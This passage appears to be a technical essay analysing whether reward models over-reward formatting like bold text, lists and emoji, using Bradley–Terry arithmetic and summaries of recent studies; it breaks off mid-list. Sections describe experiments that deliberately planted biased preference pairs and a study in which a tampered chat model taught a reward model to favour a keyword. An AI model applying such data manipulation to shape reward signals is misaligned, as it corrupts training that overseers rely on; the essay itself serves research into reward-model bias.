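The test of writing style comes closest to measuring the effect of formatting. Fein and colleagues calculated how predictable each answer was to one language model compared with a panel of others, then correlated that figure with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. Habits such as using many bullet points could contribute to these correlations, along with vocabulary and tone.

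*RewardExplainer* (2026) also searched for unknown preferences, using 50 pairs of answers scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B. It identified six possible biases, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and putting numbers on uncertainty. A search with so few pairs could easily miss a preference about emoji, because hardly any of the answers would be likely to contain emoji.

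## Is the reward for formatting larger than the labels justify?

Whether the reward is too large depends on how many points the format adds. Win rates can't settle this, because even a reward model that fits its labels perfectly could score the formatted version higher every time. FsfairX offers the best available comparison, because Zhang and colleagues counted formats in its training data. Its preferences lean the same way as the labels for all six formats they tested, but they published no reward margins, so we can't tell from their results whether those preferences are too strong.

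### The margin that fits the labels best

A very simple reward model could score answers only on whether they contain bold text, giving those that do *m* points more than those that don't. In its training data, labellers preferred the bold answer in *a* of the discordant pairs, where only one answer contains bold text, and the plain answer in *b* of them.

When labellers chose the bold answer, the Bradley–Terry formula gave that choice a probability of σ(m). When they chose the plain answer, it gave that choice a probability of 1 − σ(m). The total loss from the discordant pairs is therefore:

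loss(m) = −a ln σ(m) − b ln(1 − σ(m))

The loss is lowest where its slope is zero:

−a(1 − σ(m)) + b σ(m) = 0

Solving this gives:

σ(m) = a / (a + b), or equivalently m = ln(a / b)

The best-fitting model therefore predicts that labellers will choose the answer with bold text exactly as often as they did, at the label preference rate. Pairs with bold text in both answers or in neither don't affect m, because the model scores their two answers equally whatever m is, so each pair adds the same constant, ln 2, to the loss.

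How common a format is therefore doesn't affect its best margin. In the invented dataset of 1,000 pairs from the first section, bold text won 32 discordant pairs and lost 8, so its best margin is ln 4, or about 1.39. Lists won 150 and lost 110, so their best margin is only 0.31, although they were roughly ten times as common among the preferred answers. Adding a million pairs without any bold text would leave the 1.39 unchanged. A large margin for a rare format is not necessarily a mistake.

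The margin is less certain when a format is rare. The standard error of ln(a/b) is roughly √(1/a + 1/b), which is 0.40 for bold text in this example and 0.13 for lists. If the formatted answer never loses, b is zero and no finite margin minimises the training loss, so the margin keeps growing until training stops or something else limits it. Zhang and colleagues deliberately created this situation in an experiment that added only pairs won by the formatted answer.

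Bharadwaj and colleagues counted lists in the Skywork data. When only one answer in a pair had a list, that answer was preferred 65.5% of the time, which justifies a reward margin of ln(0.655/0.345), or about 0.64.

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, derive a more general formula for DPO that covers many features at once and assumes small score differences. For a single yes-or-no format, with DPO's scaling constant set to 1, it reduces to 2(a − b)/(a + b). This gives 0.62 for the Skywork lists, close to the exact 0.64. The total number of pairs cancels out here too. More data of the same kind would increase a and b in proportion, so the estimate would become more precise but the margin would not shrink.

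### Consistency and size

A reward model that adds 0.64 points to every answer with a list fits the Skywork labels, but its format win rate for lists is 100%.

The same thing happens when labellers only slightly prefer a format. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, calculate how reward scores would change if stress shifted annotators' choices. Moving a preference from 50% to 53% changes the fitted score difference by about 0.12. If a format added that much to every answer's score, the formatted version would win 100% of the time.

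| Label preference rate | Margin that fits it | Win rate if every answer gains exactly that margin |
|---|---|---|
| 53% | 0.12 | 100% |
| 58% | 0.32 | 100% |
| 65.5% | 0.64 | 100% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 100% |
| 95.5% | 3.06 | 100% |

FsfairX scored the bold version higher in 95.5% of minimal pairs. That alone doesn't prove that the model rewards bold text more than the labels justify, because an average margin of 0.3 could produce this win rate as easily as one of 3.

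Real margins vary from answer to answer, and the win rate depends on the average margin relative to this variation. If FsfairX's margins followed a bell curve, its 95.5% win rate for bold text would mean an average margin 1.7 standard deviations above zero, and its 68.5% for lists would mean about 0.5. Bold text and lists could still add the same number of points on average if the margins for lists varied about 3.5 times as much. They may well vary more, since lists suit some answers much better than others and are harder to remove cleanly.

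Bharadwaj and colleagues' evidence of over-reliance has a similar limitation. Across five features, including list formatting, they found an average correlation of +0.36 between a feature's presence and a reward model's choices, compared with −0.12 for people's choices. But they recorded only which answer the reward model scored higher, not by how much, and this can inflate the correlation considerably. If labels favour the list in 65.5% of pairs where only one answer has one, the correlation between lists and labels in those pairs is about 0.31. A reward model that added 0.64 points to every answer with a list would fit those labels, but it would choose the list every time in pairs that differ only in list formatting, so the correlation for its choices would be 1.

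A fairer test is to convert the reward margin on minimal pairs into a probability with the logistic function and compare it with the label preference rate. If lists add 2 points, the model predicts that labellers will choose them 88% of the time, far above the 65.5% in the labels. If lists add 0.64 points, the prediction matches the labels.

When margins vary, each should be converted to a predicted preference before averaging. If lists add 3 points to half of the answers and nothing to the rest, the predicted preference is 95% for the answers that gain and 50% for the others, an average of 73%. Converting the average margin of 1.5 instead would give 82%.

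### FsfairX and its training data

FsfairX's developers trained it on RLHFlow-Preference. Zhang and colleagues counted bold text, lists, emoji, links, exclamation marks and affirmative openings such as "Sure, here are five countries".

The "split" in the table below is the share of preferred answers with a format, divided by the sum of the shares for preferred and rejected answers. For example, bold text appears in 2.40% of preferred answers and 1.74% of rejected ones, so its split is 58:42. The next column shows what the label preference rate would be if half of the formatted answers in whichever group, preferred or rejected, has fewer of them were in pairs where both answers had the format. This is an illustration, since the true overlap is unknown.

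| Format | Preferred : rejected | Label preference rate with that overlap | FsfairX win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 58 : 42 | 64% | 95.5% |
| Lists | 58 : 42 | 64% | 68.5% |
| Links | 53 : 47 | 56% | 64.5% |
| Affirmative openings | 52 : 48 | 53% | 59.5% |
| Exclamation marks | 49 : 51 | 48% | 28.5% |
| Emoji | 45 : 55 | 40% | 15% |

For all six formats, FsfairX usually scores an answer higher with the format if it is more common among preferred answers, and lower if it is more common among rejected answers. If the two directions were unrelated, all six would match only one time in 64. But the formats aren't fully independent, because an opening such as "Sure!" counts as both an affirmative opening and an exclamation mark.

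The agreement suggests that FsfairX learned these preferences from its labels, but the underlying language model or features that accompany the formats could also have contributed. We can't tell from the win rates whether FsfairX exaggerated what it learned. Exclamation marks are split almost evenly in the labels, yet they lower the score in 71.5% of minimal pairs. A penalty small enough to fit the labels could produce that rate.

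The split always understates how strongly the labels lean, unless no pair has the format in both answers. Let P be the percentage of preferred answers with the format, R the percentage of rejected answers with it, and c the percentage of pairs in which both answers have it. Then:

a / b = (P − c) / (R − c)

Subtracting the same amount from both numbers moves their ratio further from 1. For bold text, the label preference rate is 58% if c is zero, 64% if c is 0.87 and 79% if c is 1.5. The margins that would fit these rates are 0.32, 0.56 and 1.32. Judging whether FsfairX adds too many points for bold text therefore requires both its margins and the number of overlapping pairs.

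Bold text and lists have nearly identical splits but very different win rates. More overlap among the bold answers could mean that the labels favour bold text more strongly than the table suggests. But the gap in win rates could also arise without a stronger preference in the labels, if lists have more variable effects on the score.

The reward margins that Wang and colleagues measured for Skywork-V2-8B can't be compared with the 65.5% that Bharadwaj and colleagues found. The 65.5% comes from labels used to train another model, and Skywork-V2-8B's developers trained it on a newer collection.

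### Zephyr and UltraFeedback

The other direct comparison gives a different result. Zhang and colleagues report that Zephyr, a model trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, favours only exclamation marks and links, and they call this consistent with the training data. But in their own figures, exclamation marks are less common in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones.

| Format | Preferred : rejected in UltraFeedback | Zephyr win rate | Same direction? |
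|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 55 : 45 | 37.5% | No |
| Lists | 55 : 45 | 50% or 82% | Unclear |
| Links | 58 : 42 | 58% | Yes |
| Affirmative openings | 48 : 52 | 21% | Yes |
| Exclamation marks | 48 : 52 | 72% | No |
| Emoji | 52 : 48 | 26.5% | No |

Zephyr's scores for bold text also run opposite to the labels. Bold text appears in 3.15% of the preferred answers and 2.62% of the rejected ones, yet Zephyr scores the bold version lower in 62.5% of minimal pairs. Sampling chance is unlikely to explain the mismatch for either bold text or exclamation marks, because UltraFeedback has about 320 more preferred than rejected answers with bold text, and about 890 fewer with exclamation marks. The emoji mismatch means less, because chance could easily produce the gap between about 660 preferred answers with emoji and 611 rejected ones.

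The evidence on lists is inconclusive because the published win rates conflict. If Zephyr's win rate for lists is 82%, its preference matches its labels, but if the rate is 50%, it has no consistent preference even though the labels favour lists.

How DPO models score answers may explain part of the mismatch. Zephyr's score compares the probability it gives each token, or short piece of text, with the probability its base model gives, and adds up the results. If training made Zephyr slightly less likely than its base model to produce most tokens, extra characters would tend to lower the score, whatever the labels favoured. Bold markers, emoji and affirmative openings all add characters, and all have low win rates. Replacing an exclamation mark with a full stop hardly changes the length. Links fit this explanation less well because they add characters but have a win rate of 58%.

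The test answers also came from different chat models than the answers in UltraFeedback, so Zephyr may have been scoring unfamiliar text. Whatever the cause, whether a format is more common in the preferred answers in the training data doesn't reliably predict whether the trained model favours it. The direction in the data matches the direction in the model in 8 of 11 cases across the two models, excluding Zephyr's disputed result for lists. Chance alone would produce at least 8 matches about one time in nine.

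### Length and answer quality

The formula ln(a/b) gives the best margin for a model that scores answers on format alone. Real answers also differ in length and quality, which can make the justified margin smaller or larger.

The margin should be smaller if better answers happen to contain more formatting. For example, in 100 pairs where only one answer uses bold text, the bold answer might be the better one 80 times. If labellers ignore the bold text and choose the better answer 75% of the time, they will choose the bold answer in 60 of those 80 pairs and in 5 of the 20 where it is worse, or 65 in all.

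A reward model that couldn't measure quality would fit these labels best by adding ln(65/35), or 0.62 points, for bold text, while one that measured quality perfectly would add nothing. A real reward model measures quality imperfectly, so it could add anywhere from 0 to 0.62 points. If it added the full 0.62, it would match the label preference rate but be wrong on every minimal pair, because these labellers have no preference between two versions of an answer that differ only in bold text.

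A reward model can give weight to a format because it appears more often in preferred answers, or because it correlates with features that matter to labellers. Moya and colleagues treat the second as a separate source of reliance, which they call correlation leakage. The two effects can cancel out, as they do for the model that judges quality perfectly.

Zilinskas and colleagues show how much of an apparent preference can disappear after controlling for other features. They modelled the votes on the French site with a separate strength for each chatbot. They then estimated how an answer's odds of winning changed when the difference between its use of a format and its rival's increased by one standard deviation.

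| Format | Format alone | With the other formats | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |

The other formats are headers, code blocks and whichever of the three the row does not cover. The language measures cover readability, vocabulary and sentence structure. The final column uses 127,092 votes, fewer than the 137,113 in the other columns, because some answers lacked a measurement. On the smaller set of votes, adding length and language reduced the estimate for bold text from 20.4% to 11.0%. The final estimate for lists is too small to distinguish from zero.

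These percentages concern the amount of formatting rather than its presence, so they can't be converted directly into a justified reward margin. FsfairX and Zephyr also weren't trained on these votes. Still, the percentages suggest that simply counting wins and losses could greatly overstate the preference for lists and, to a lesser extent, the preference for bold text.

Even the final column may not isolate each format's effect. Zilinskas and colleagues warn that their data can't cleanly separate features that usually appear together, and that a longer answer may win because it is more complete. They also tested whether one format changes the effect of another, for example whether bold text matters more in an answer with headers. None of the ten combinations had a clear effect beyond those of the individual formats, which supports treating the effects as additive.

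Differences in content can also make ln(a/b) too small. Suppose labellers value bold text at 1 point, but the two answers also differ by 3 points in content, with the bold answer better half the time. When the bold answer has better content, it leads by 4 points in total and labellers choose it 98% of the time. When it has worse content, it trails by 2 points and they choose it 12% of the time. Overall, they choose the bold answer only 55% of the time, which makes ln(a/b) 0.20. A reward model that added the correct 1 point would then appear to exaggerate the preference fivefold.

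Preferred answers in RLHFlow-Preference average 167 words and rejected ones 140, so length may explain some of the advantage of bold text and lists. But large differences in quality between the answers could hide part of any real preference for formatting.

### Data that would settle the question

The count missing for FsfairX is easy to get because RLHFlow-Preference is public. A researcher could count its discordant pairs instead of inferring a range from published shares. Getting the reward margins would require scoring minimal pairs again and keeping the scores.

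To allow for differences in content, the researcher could also test FsfairX on ordinary discordant pairs that it hadn't trained on. When a logistic regression with its own weight for bold text reaches its lowest loss, its average predicted probability for the bold answer equals the rate at which labellers preferred that answer, whatever other features it uses. In the last example, predictions of 98% and 12% average to the observed 55%. A large neural network's average may not match the label rate exactly. If FsfairX gave bold answers an average probability of 70% and labellers chose them 60% of the time, it would be overrating those answers. Minimal pairs could then show whether the bold text itself was responsible.

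A model is calibrated if, for example, outcomes to which it gives a 70% probability occur 70% of the time. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) measured calibration for reward models on RewardBench 2, where each model picks the best of four answers. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, though not always. But general measures like this are too broad to test the reward for formatting, because an average over all prompts could easily miss a problem with a rare format. In RLHFlow-Preference, at most 4.14% of pairs can be discordant for bold text, so an error of 30 percentage points on every one of them would change the overall average by no more than about 1.2 points.

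Researchers would have to collect labels differently to separate the effect of formatting from that of quality. They could add or remove formatting at random before showing answers to labellers, so that better answers would be no more likely to contain bold text than worse ones. They could then measure how much labellers prefer the formatting itself, and compare that with the preference of a reward model trained on the same labels.

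Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) used a related design for emoji in *Selective Tie Learning*. They took pairs of safe and unsafe answers in which the safe answer was always preferred, and inserted different numbers of the same emoji into the two answers. Safe answers usually received more emoji in the training data and fewer in the test data, so a model that relied on emoji would make more mistakes on the test. Because the researchers controlled the emoji counts, they knew that emoji had played no part in the original preference.

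Their measure of reliance also suits this question better than a win rate does. They average the squared score difference between paired answers that differ only in irrelevant features. This captures the size of the effect and prevents gains on some answers from cancelling losses on others. However, the measure treats any effect of the chosen features as unwanted, which is reasonable for emoji that the researchers inserted but not for formatting that helps the reader.

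## How few labelled examples does it take to create the preference?

About 500 added training pairs gave one reward model a strong preference for bold text, and about 100 gave another a clear preference for lists. Zhang and colleagues created both preferences deliberately, by removing the formatting from the data and then adding the pairs. They didn't try the same with emoji.

### Adding pairs to filtered data

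The experiment had five steps:

1. They paired UltraFeedback answers to the same prompt whose GPT-4 scores differed by more than 1.0, so that one answer was clearly better.
2. They deleted every pair in which either answer contained the format.
3. They made new minimal pairs the same way they had made their test pairs, and labelled the formatted version as preferred every time.
4. They mixed a small number of these pairs into the filtered data and trained a reward model on the mixture for one epoch, meaning one pass through the data. The starting point was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta.
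5. They measured the format win rate on 200 test pairs per format.

| Pairs added | Approximate number | Bold text win rate | List win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 100 | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 250 | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 500 | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | 1,000 | not reported | 79.5% |
| 0.70% bold and 1.40% lists | 500 and 1,000 | 83.0% | 80.0% |

In the rows from 0.14% to 1.40%, each win rate comes from a reward model trained with only that format added.

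The preference for lists grew with fewer examples than the preference for bold text. The first 100 bold pairs raised the number of wins from 115 to 122 out of 200, which could easily be chance, and the large increase came between 250 and 500 pairs. For lists, the first 100 pairs raised the number of wins from 102 to 143, and the next 900 added only 16. Zhang and colleagues give a single figure for each setting, so the exact shape of both curves is uncertain, but chance can't explain the overall rise in either.

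The experiment that added lists and bold text at once used twice as many list pairs as bold pairs, because the preference for bold text tended to dominate when the numbers were equal.

The added pairs and the test pairs came from the same process, which may have made the preferences look more general than they were. This matters most for lists, because removing bullets can leave an awkward layout. Some of the jump after 100 pairs could come from a reward model learning to penalise that layout rather than to reward lists.

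### How many pairs the percentages represent

The paper reports the added pairs only as percentages. Those percentages of 71,600, the stated size of the base dataset, come to almost exactly 100, 250, 500 and 1,000 pairs, which are probably the numbers used.

The size of the filtered dataset is less certain. The published paper says that 71,600 pairs remained after the score-gap filter, but in an earlier version Zhang and colleagues say that 71,600 remained after they deleted the formatted pairs. If the deletion came after the 71,600 count and removed 57% of the pairs, as it did in their later test of filtering, about 31,000 would be left. The 500 bold pairs would be 1.6% of the training data instead of 0.7%.

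The two versions also give different learning rates, 0.000001 in the published version and 0.000005 in the earlier one, but report identical results. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the model. A higher rate would let each added pair change the scores more, so the number of pairs needed probably depends on this setting.

### The same recipe on unfiltered data

Zhang and colleagues also trained a reward model with the same recipe but kept the formatted pairs and added none of their own. Under this model, bold text had a win rate of 89.0% and lists had a win rate of 92.5%.

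Both runs used the same starting model and training settings, so the large difference from the filtered run must come mostly from the deleted pairs. This is stronger evidence than the match between FsfairX's preferences and its training data, which didn't show how much of the preference came from the underlying language model. It still doesn't show that the labellers liked the formatting itself, because the answers in the deleted pairs also differed in content.

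The result also helps explain why Zephyr, trained on UltraFeedback with DPO, usually scored bold text lower. A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on pairs from the same collection strongly favours bold text, so Zephyr's lower scores probably have more to do with how DPO models score answers, or with its starting model, than with UltraFeedback's labels.

One way to compare the natural labels with the added ones is to subtract the share of rejected answers that contain a format from the share of preferred answers that contain it. Pairs with the format in both answers cancel out, so this surplus is the share of pairs where only the preferred answer has the format, minus the share where only the rejected answer does. In the added pairs, only the preferred answer has the format, so their surplus equals the share of pairs added.

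| | Surplus in UltraFeedback | Win rate, unfiltered | Largest share added | Win rate with that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 0.5% to 1.3% | 89.0% | 0.70% | 88.0% |
| Lists | 6.6% to 10.9% | 92.5% | 1.40% | 79.5% |

The lower surplus figures come from the 61,135 pairs counted in the published paper, and the higher ones from 340,025 pairs in the earlier version. The training data may differ from both because it includes only pairs with a large score gap.

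For bold text, the surplus of wins in the natural data is close to the share of biased pairs added, and the win rates are almost equal. For lists, the natural data has a much larger surplus and produces a higher win rate. So the effect of 500 deliberately biased pairs is not especially strong compared with that of ordinary UltraFeedback, which contains a similar surplus of wins for bold text, spread over thousands of pairs, some favouring the answer with bold text and others the answer without it.

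### Why so few pairs are enough

In an ordinary preference pair, the two answers differ in accuracy, length, tone and much else, and the reward model can reduce its loss by giving more weight to any of these. In an added pair, the answers differ only in format, apart from any traces left by removing it, so the model can reduce its loss only by scoring the format higher.

The formatted answer also wins in every added pair, and the filtered data contains no pair in which it loses. Because no example lowers the score for the format, the reward margin grows until training stops.

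A simplified model shows how fast this can happen. Suppose the format adds *m* points to every answer, starting from zero, and training moves *m* in small steps of size η. Each added pair then changes *m* in proportion to the probability that the model gives to the wrong choice:

Δm = η(1 − σ(m))

After *k* pairs, *m* approximately satisfies:

m + e^m = 1 + ηk

If labellers chose the formatted version only 58% of the time, the average change per pair would be η(0.58 − σ(m)). The first change would then be 0.08η instead of 0.5η, about a sixth as large, and *m* would settle at 0.32. The table uses an invented step size of 0.01.

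| Minimal pairs added | Margin if the format always wins | Margin if it wins 58% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.44 | 0.07 |
| 250 | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| 500 | 1.50 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 2.18 | 0.30 |
| No limit | keeps growing | 0.32 |

Zhang and colleagues tested only the situation in the middle column. Their experiment shows that rare labels can create a strong preference if they are consistent, but not that a reward model magnifies a weak and inconsistent preference in its labels.

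The win rates couldn't show this anyway, because they don't measure how many points a format adds. If the margins followed a bell curve, the rise from 57.5% to 88.0% for bold text would mean the average margin rose from about 0.2 to 1.2 standard deviations above zero. Zhang and colleagues don't report the increase in points.

Another reason so few pairs suffice may be that the language model can already recognise the format. Sun and colleagues looked for Markdown features inside reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B, using different numbers of minimal pairs. The selection was less stable with 50 pairs, but 100 gave results comparable to their usual 500. When they took pairs from a benchmark instead of writing their own, seven of the top ten features were the same. If the starting model already represents bold text this clearly, reward training only has to teach it how to score that text.

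Minimal pairs can also reduce the preference. In a method called tie training, developers add pairs of equally good answers that differ in an irrelevant feature, and label them as ties. Each tie pulls the score for that feature towards zero. *Selective Tie Learning* showed experimentally that a small, well-chosen set of ties reduced reliance on such features about as much as a larger random set.

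The best-known evidence for the claim that reward models magnify weak tendencies in natural data concerns length. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier work in which labellers chose the longer answer 56% to 63% of the time across open datasets, while the scores of reward models trained on such data correlated strongly with length. A win percentage and a correlation are different measures, so the correlation can look much larger without any magnification. A direct test for formatting would add training pairs that differ only in formatting, with the formatted version winning, say, 58% of the time, and check whether its average score margin exceeds 0.32, the log-odds of 58%.

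### The 57.5% left after filtering

Even with no pairs added, the reward model trained on filtered data scored the bold version higher in 57.5% of test pairs. Zhang and colleagues call this a significant bias and conclude that deleting formatted examples doesn't completely remove the preference.

The evidence for a remaining preference is weak. With 200 test pairs, 57.5% is about 2.1 standard errors above 50%. Chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about one time in 25. The researchers tested two formats, and the win rate for lists was 51.0%. In a later run that deleted all pairs with bold text or lists, the win rates were 49.0% for bold text and 52.5% for lists, so the preference for bold text didn't recur.

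If the preference was real, it may have come from the starting model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from two chat models, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, on the same preference pairs with the same settings. They then had each reward model score possible one-word answers to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever. The Llama version gave relatively higher scores to words about achievement, and the Gemma version to words about relationships. The gap was widest at the start of training and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through.

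In their experiments, substantially reducing the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more. Zhang and colleagues' filtered dataset was smaller, so a preference in the starting model could plausibly have remained after training.

In a study of values, Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that the original Gemma and Llama chat models gave to each possible first token of an answer. The token that most strongly set Gemma apart from Llama was a double asterisk, which starts bold text, ahead of "Love". Chat models evidently differ in how likely they are to begin an answer in bold, but the study didn't test whether reward models built on them differ in the same way.

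Zhang and colleagues' results don't fit well with a simple version of this explanation, in which a reward model favours whatever its starting model tends to write. In the earlier version of their paper, they report that Llama-3-8B-Instruct used lists in 67.5% of its answers to AlpacaEval prompts and bold text in 54%. On that explanation, lists should have kept at least as large an advantage as bold text, but the filtered reward model showed no clear preference for lists.

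The preference could also come from the remaining training pairs. They may have contained other forms of emphasis, such as headings or capital letters, and a reward for those could carry over to bold text.

### A keyword that came with better answers

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, created a preference for a word, not a format, and did so without minimal pairs. They trained a chat model so that, when a prompt contained "can you", it wrote either a good answer that kept mentioning "AI" or a bad answer that didn't. They sampled four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, had GPT-4.1 rank them, and made a preference pair from the best and the worst.

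The keyword was common in these pairs. It appeared only in the preferred answer in 41.21% of them (about 2,110 pairs) and only in the rejected answer in 0.12% (about 6). The figures were similar when people judged a sample of the same kind, at 36.05% and 1.31%.

The researchers then tested the trained reward model on 1,000 new prompts, each with two answers that had similar content but differed in whether they mentioned "AI". The version with the keyword scored higher 76.9% of the time. Its average score was 5.84, against 5.23 for the other version, a reward margin of 0.61. For that margin, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that a labeller would choose the keyword version about 65% of the time.

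When Hahm and colleagues gave GPT-4.1, the labeller, pairs of answers with similar content, it chose the version without the keyword 79.4% of the time. The reward model had learned to favour a keyword that its labeller tended to reject, because the labels recorded which answer was better but not why.

Yet the margin is small compared with what the counts alone would support. A reward model whose only input was the keyword would fit these labels best by adding about 5.8 points for it. The actual model added 0.61, presumably because it could detect most of the difference in quality directly and so relied less on the keyword. Here too, the experiment doesn't show a reward model magnifying a weak preference, since answers containing the keyword were almost always the preferred ones.

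The effect depended on the keyword being linked with answer quality. When Hahm and colleagues trained the chat model to write equally good answers with and without the keyword, the keyword appeared only in the preferred answer in 5.74% of pairs and only in the rejected answer in 9.21%. Choosing answers with the resulting reward model no longer made the keyword more common.

They also mixed keyword pairs into ordinary preference data at 0%, 3% and 5%. The keyword became more common in the selected answers only at 5%, well above the 0.70% that was enough for bold text. The difference would make sense if a model learns less about the keyword from a pair that also differs in quality than from a minimal pair, although the two experiments measured different outcomes. The gap may also be smaller when counted in pairs rather than percentages. If the mixed datasets were as large as the original 5,120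 pairs, 5% would be about 256 pairs, within the range that Zhang and colleagues used.

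## Do people like the formatting as much as reward models do?

People favour lists about as much as reward models do, at least when the question is short. In the one direct comparison, people and reward models chose the more structured version of an answer about equally often. There is no known experiment in which people chose between two answers that differed only in bold text or only in emoji. Votes on ordinary answers suggest that bold text influences people less than it influences one leading reward model, and that people on average don't share that model's strong bias against emoji.

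### People and reward models on the same pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, then make a more structured and a less structured version of each answer by double rewriting. Three people judged each pair. They could call it a tie, and they had to give a written reason. The researchers then scored the same pairs with four reward models trained on the Skywork data.

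They report two measures:

- Skew is their version of the format win rate. The human equivalent is the share of pairs in which most of the three people chose the structured version.
- Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the reward model and the human majority chose different versions. Despite its name, it doesn't measure calibration.

The reward models favoured the structured version in 89.5% of pairs on average, and Bharadwaj and colleagues say people favoured it equally often. Models and people disagreed on about 15% of pairs according to one passage of the paper and 12.6% according to another. Either figure for this disagreement, which the paper calls miscalibration, is the lowest of the five features tested. For jargon and vagueness, models and people disagreed on more than half of the pairs. People chose the longer version 33.7% of the time, compared with 60.1% for the reward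 models.

GPT-4o was told to add structure, not specifically a list, so some rewritten answers may also have gained headings or bold text. The paper's printed instruction for undoing the structure is a copy of the one for removing flattery, which is probably a printing mistake because that instruction would have left the lists in place.

### How close the agreement is

The low miscalibration is weaker evidence than it looks. Of the 100 pairs, 95 had a clear human majority. If people chose the structured version in 85 of those (89.5%) and the plainer version in ten, a model that always picked the structured version would disagree with people in only 10.5% of those pairs, less often than the real models did.

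The same figures give a rough estimate of how well the models identified the exceptions. If the models also chose the plainer version in ten pairs on average, a disagreement rate of 12.6% means that people preferred it too in about four of those ten. Chance would give about one. The models therefore did better than chance at identifying pairs where structure doesn't help, but missed more than half of them.

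Taking the majority of three votes also overstates how much people agreed. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate of 80.7%, counting a unanimous pair as 1 and a two-to-one split as two-thirds. That rate implies 40 unanimous pairs and 55 splits. If the structured version won 85 of the 95 pairs, and the dissenting vote in each split went to the losing version, the structured version received between 70% and 77% of the individual votes.

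A reward margin of about 0.9 to 1.2 points would fit those votes, but the researchers don't report the models' margins.

### Why people chose structure more often than the training labels did

The label preference rate for lists in the Skywork data was 65.5%, well below the majority-vote rate of 89.5%. Part of the gap comes from taking a majority. If three people each chose the list 65.5% of the time, independently of one another, the majority would choose it 72.5% of the time. Individual votes favoured lists 70% to 77% of the time, which is much closer to the label rate.

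Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people noticed the structure more because the rewritten answers differed in little else. The study's instructions may have added to the effect by telling participants to pay close attention to both content and formatting. Someone who has to justify choosing between two answers with the same content will also probably write about the layout.

The researchers kept only single-sentence English prompts that ended in a question mark. This filter would accept "What are the health benefits of regular exercise?" but exclude "Write a eulogy for my grandfather", along with long prompts and later turns of a conversation. Prose probably works better in many of the excluded cases, so the 89.5% doesn't represent chatbot use in general.

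The paper's correlations of −0.12 for people's choices and +0.36 for a reward model's are averages across all five features, so they don't measure the preference for lists alone. If people chose the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, their correlation for structure alone would be about +0.79. The other four features would then have to average about −0.35 for the overall average to be −0.12. People chose jargon only 20.9% of the time, which is one reason their average is negative.

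### A smaller test of Markdown against prose

A small test in *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) had a different result. Two people, one of them Soumik, compared 30 pairs of answers with the same content, one in Markdown and one in plain prose. They chose Markdown in 57% of their 60 verdicts, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. They agreed with each other on 53% of the pairs, about what chance would produce.

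Soumik also had five chat models judge the pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose Markdown 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 83%, Llama 3.3 70B 73% and GPT-4o 53%. Soumik concludes that all but GPT-4o are biased. However, the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro's 97% and the two readers' 57% shows only that Gemini is more consistent than the readers, not how much more strongly it favours Markdown.

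The nearest evidence on emoji is a user survey for *SentEmojiBot* (2021), a chatbot designed for emotional conversations. Replies with emoji scored 9.8% higher for empathy than text alone, but the survey didn't measure which answer people would choose from a general assistant.

### What the votes on ordinary answers add

Votes on public websites cover far more prompts, but the answers differ in content as well as format. In *Does style matter?* (LMSYS, 2024), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang controlled for style by adding formatting and length to a Bradley–Terry model of the votes. For each feature, they divided the difference between the two answers by their combined total, then put the results on a common scale.

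Chen, Chiang and colleagues repeated the analysis with emoji and emotional tone included (*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, April 2025). The table gives the coefficients from both analyses. Each coefficient is the amount that a one-unit difference in a feature adds to the log-odds of winning.

| Feature | 2024, all features | 2024, without length | 2025, with emoji and tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | not included | 0.238 |
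| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | 0.020 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | 0.029 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 | 0.014 |
| Emoji | not included | not included | −0.004 |

For two otherwise evenly matched answers, a one-unit advantage in length raises the chance of winning from 50% to 56%. The same advantage in lists or bold text raises it to less than 51%. The coefficient for lists is more than three times as large when the analysis leaves out length, which means that much of the apparent preference for lists overlaps with a preference for longer answers.

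The emoji coefficient is close to zero, and Chen and colleagues give no margin of error for it. They also controlled for tone, and voters favoured a positive tone. If emoji appeal to readers by making an answer seem warmer, the tone coefficient may include that appeal.

A small average preference can hide strong individual preferences. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) analysed about 128,000 Arena comparisons from 2024 and 2025. They estimated how widely tastes vary, holding constant each answer's length, the chatbot that wrote it, and its accuracy as rated by a language model. Emoji were no longer rare in this data, appearing in 11% of answers.

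On average, emoji added 0.10 to a response's log-odds of winning, enough to win 52.5% of otherwise even comparisons. But the effect's standard deviation across users was 0.99, and Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 46% of users dislike emoji. Every 27 extra bold passages added 0.06, with a standard deviation across users of 0.26, which implies that about 41% of users prefer less bold text. Bulleted and numbered lists each added 0.03 or less per standard deviation.

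These estimates allow a rough comparison with Skywork-V2-8B, the reward model for which Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy measured margins on broad prompts:

- Lists made almost no difference on average, either to the reward model's scores or to the votes.
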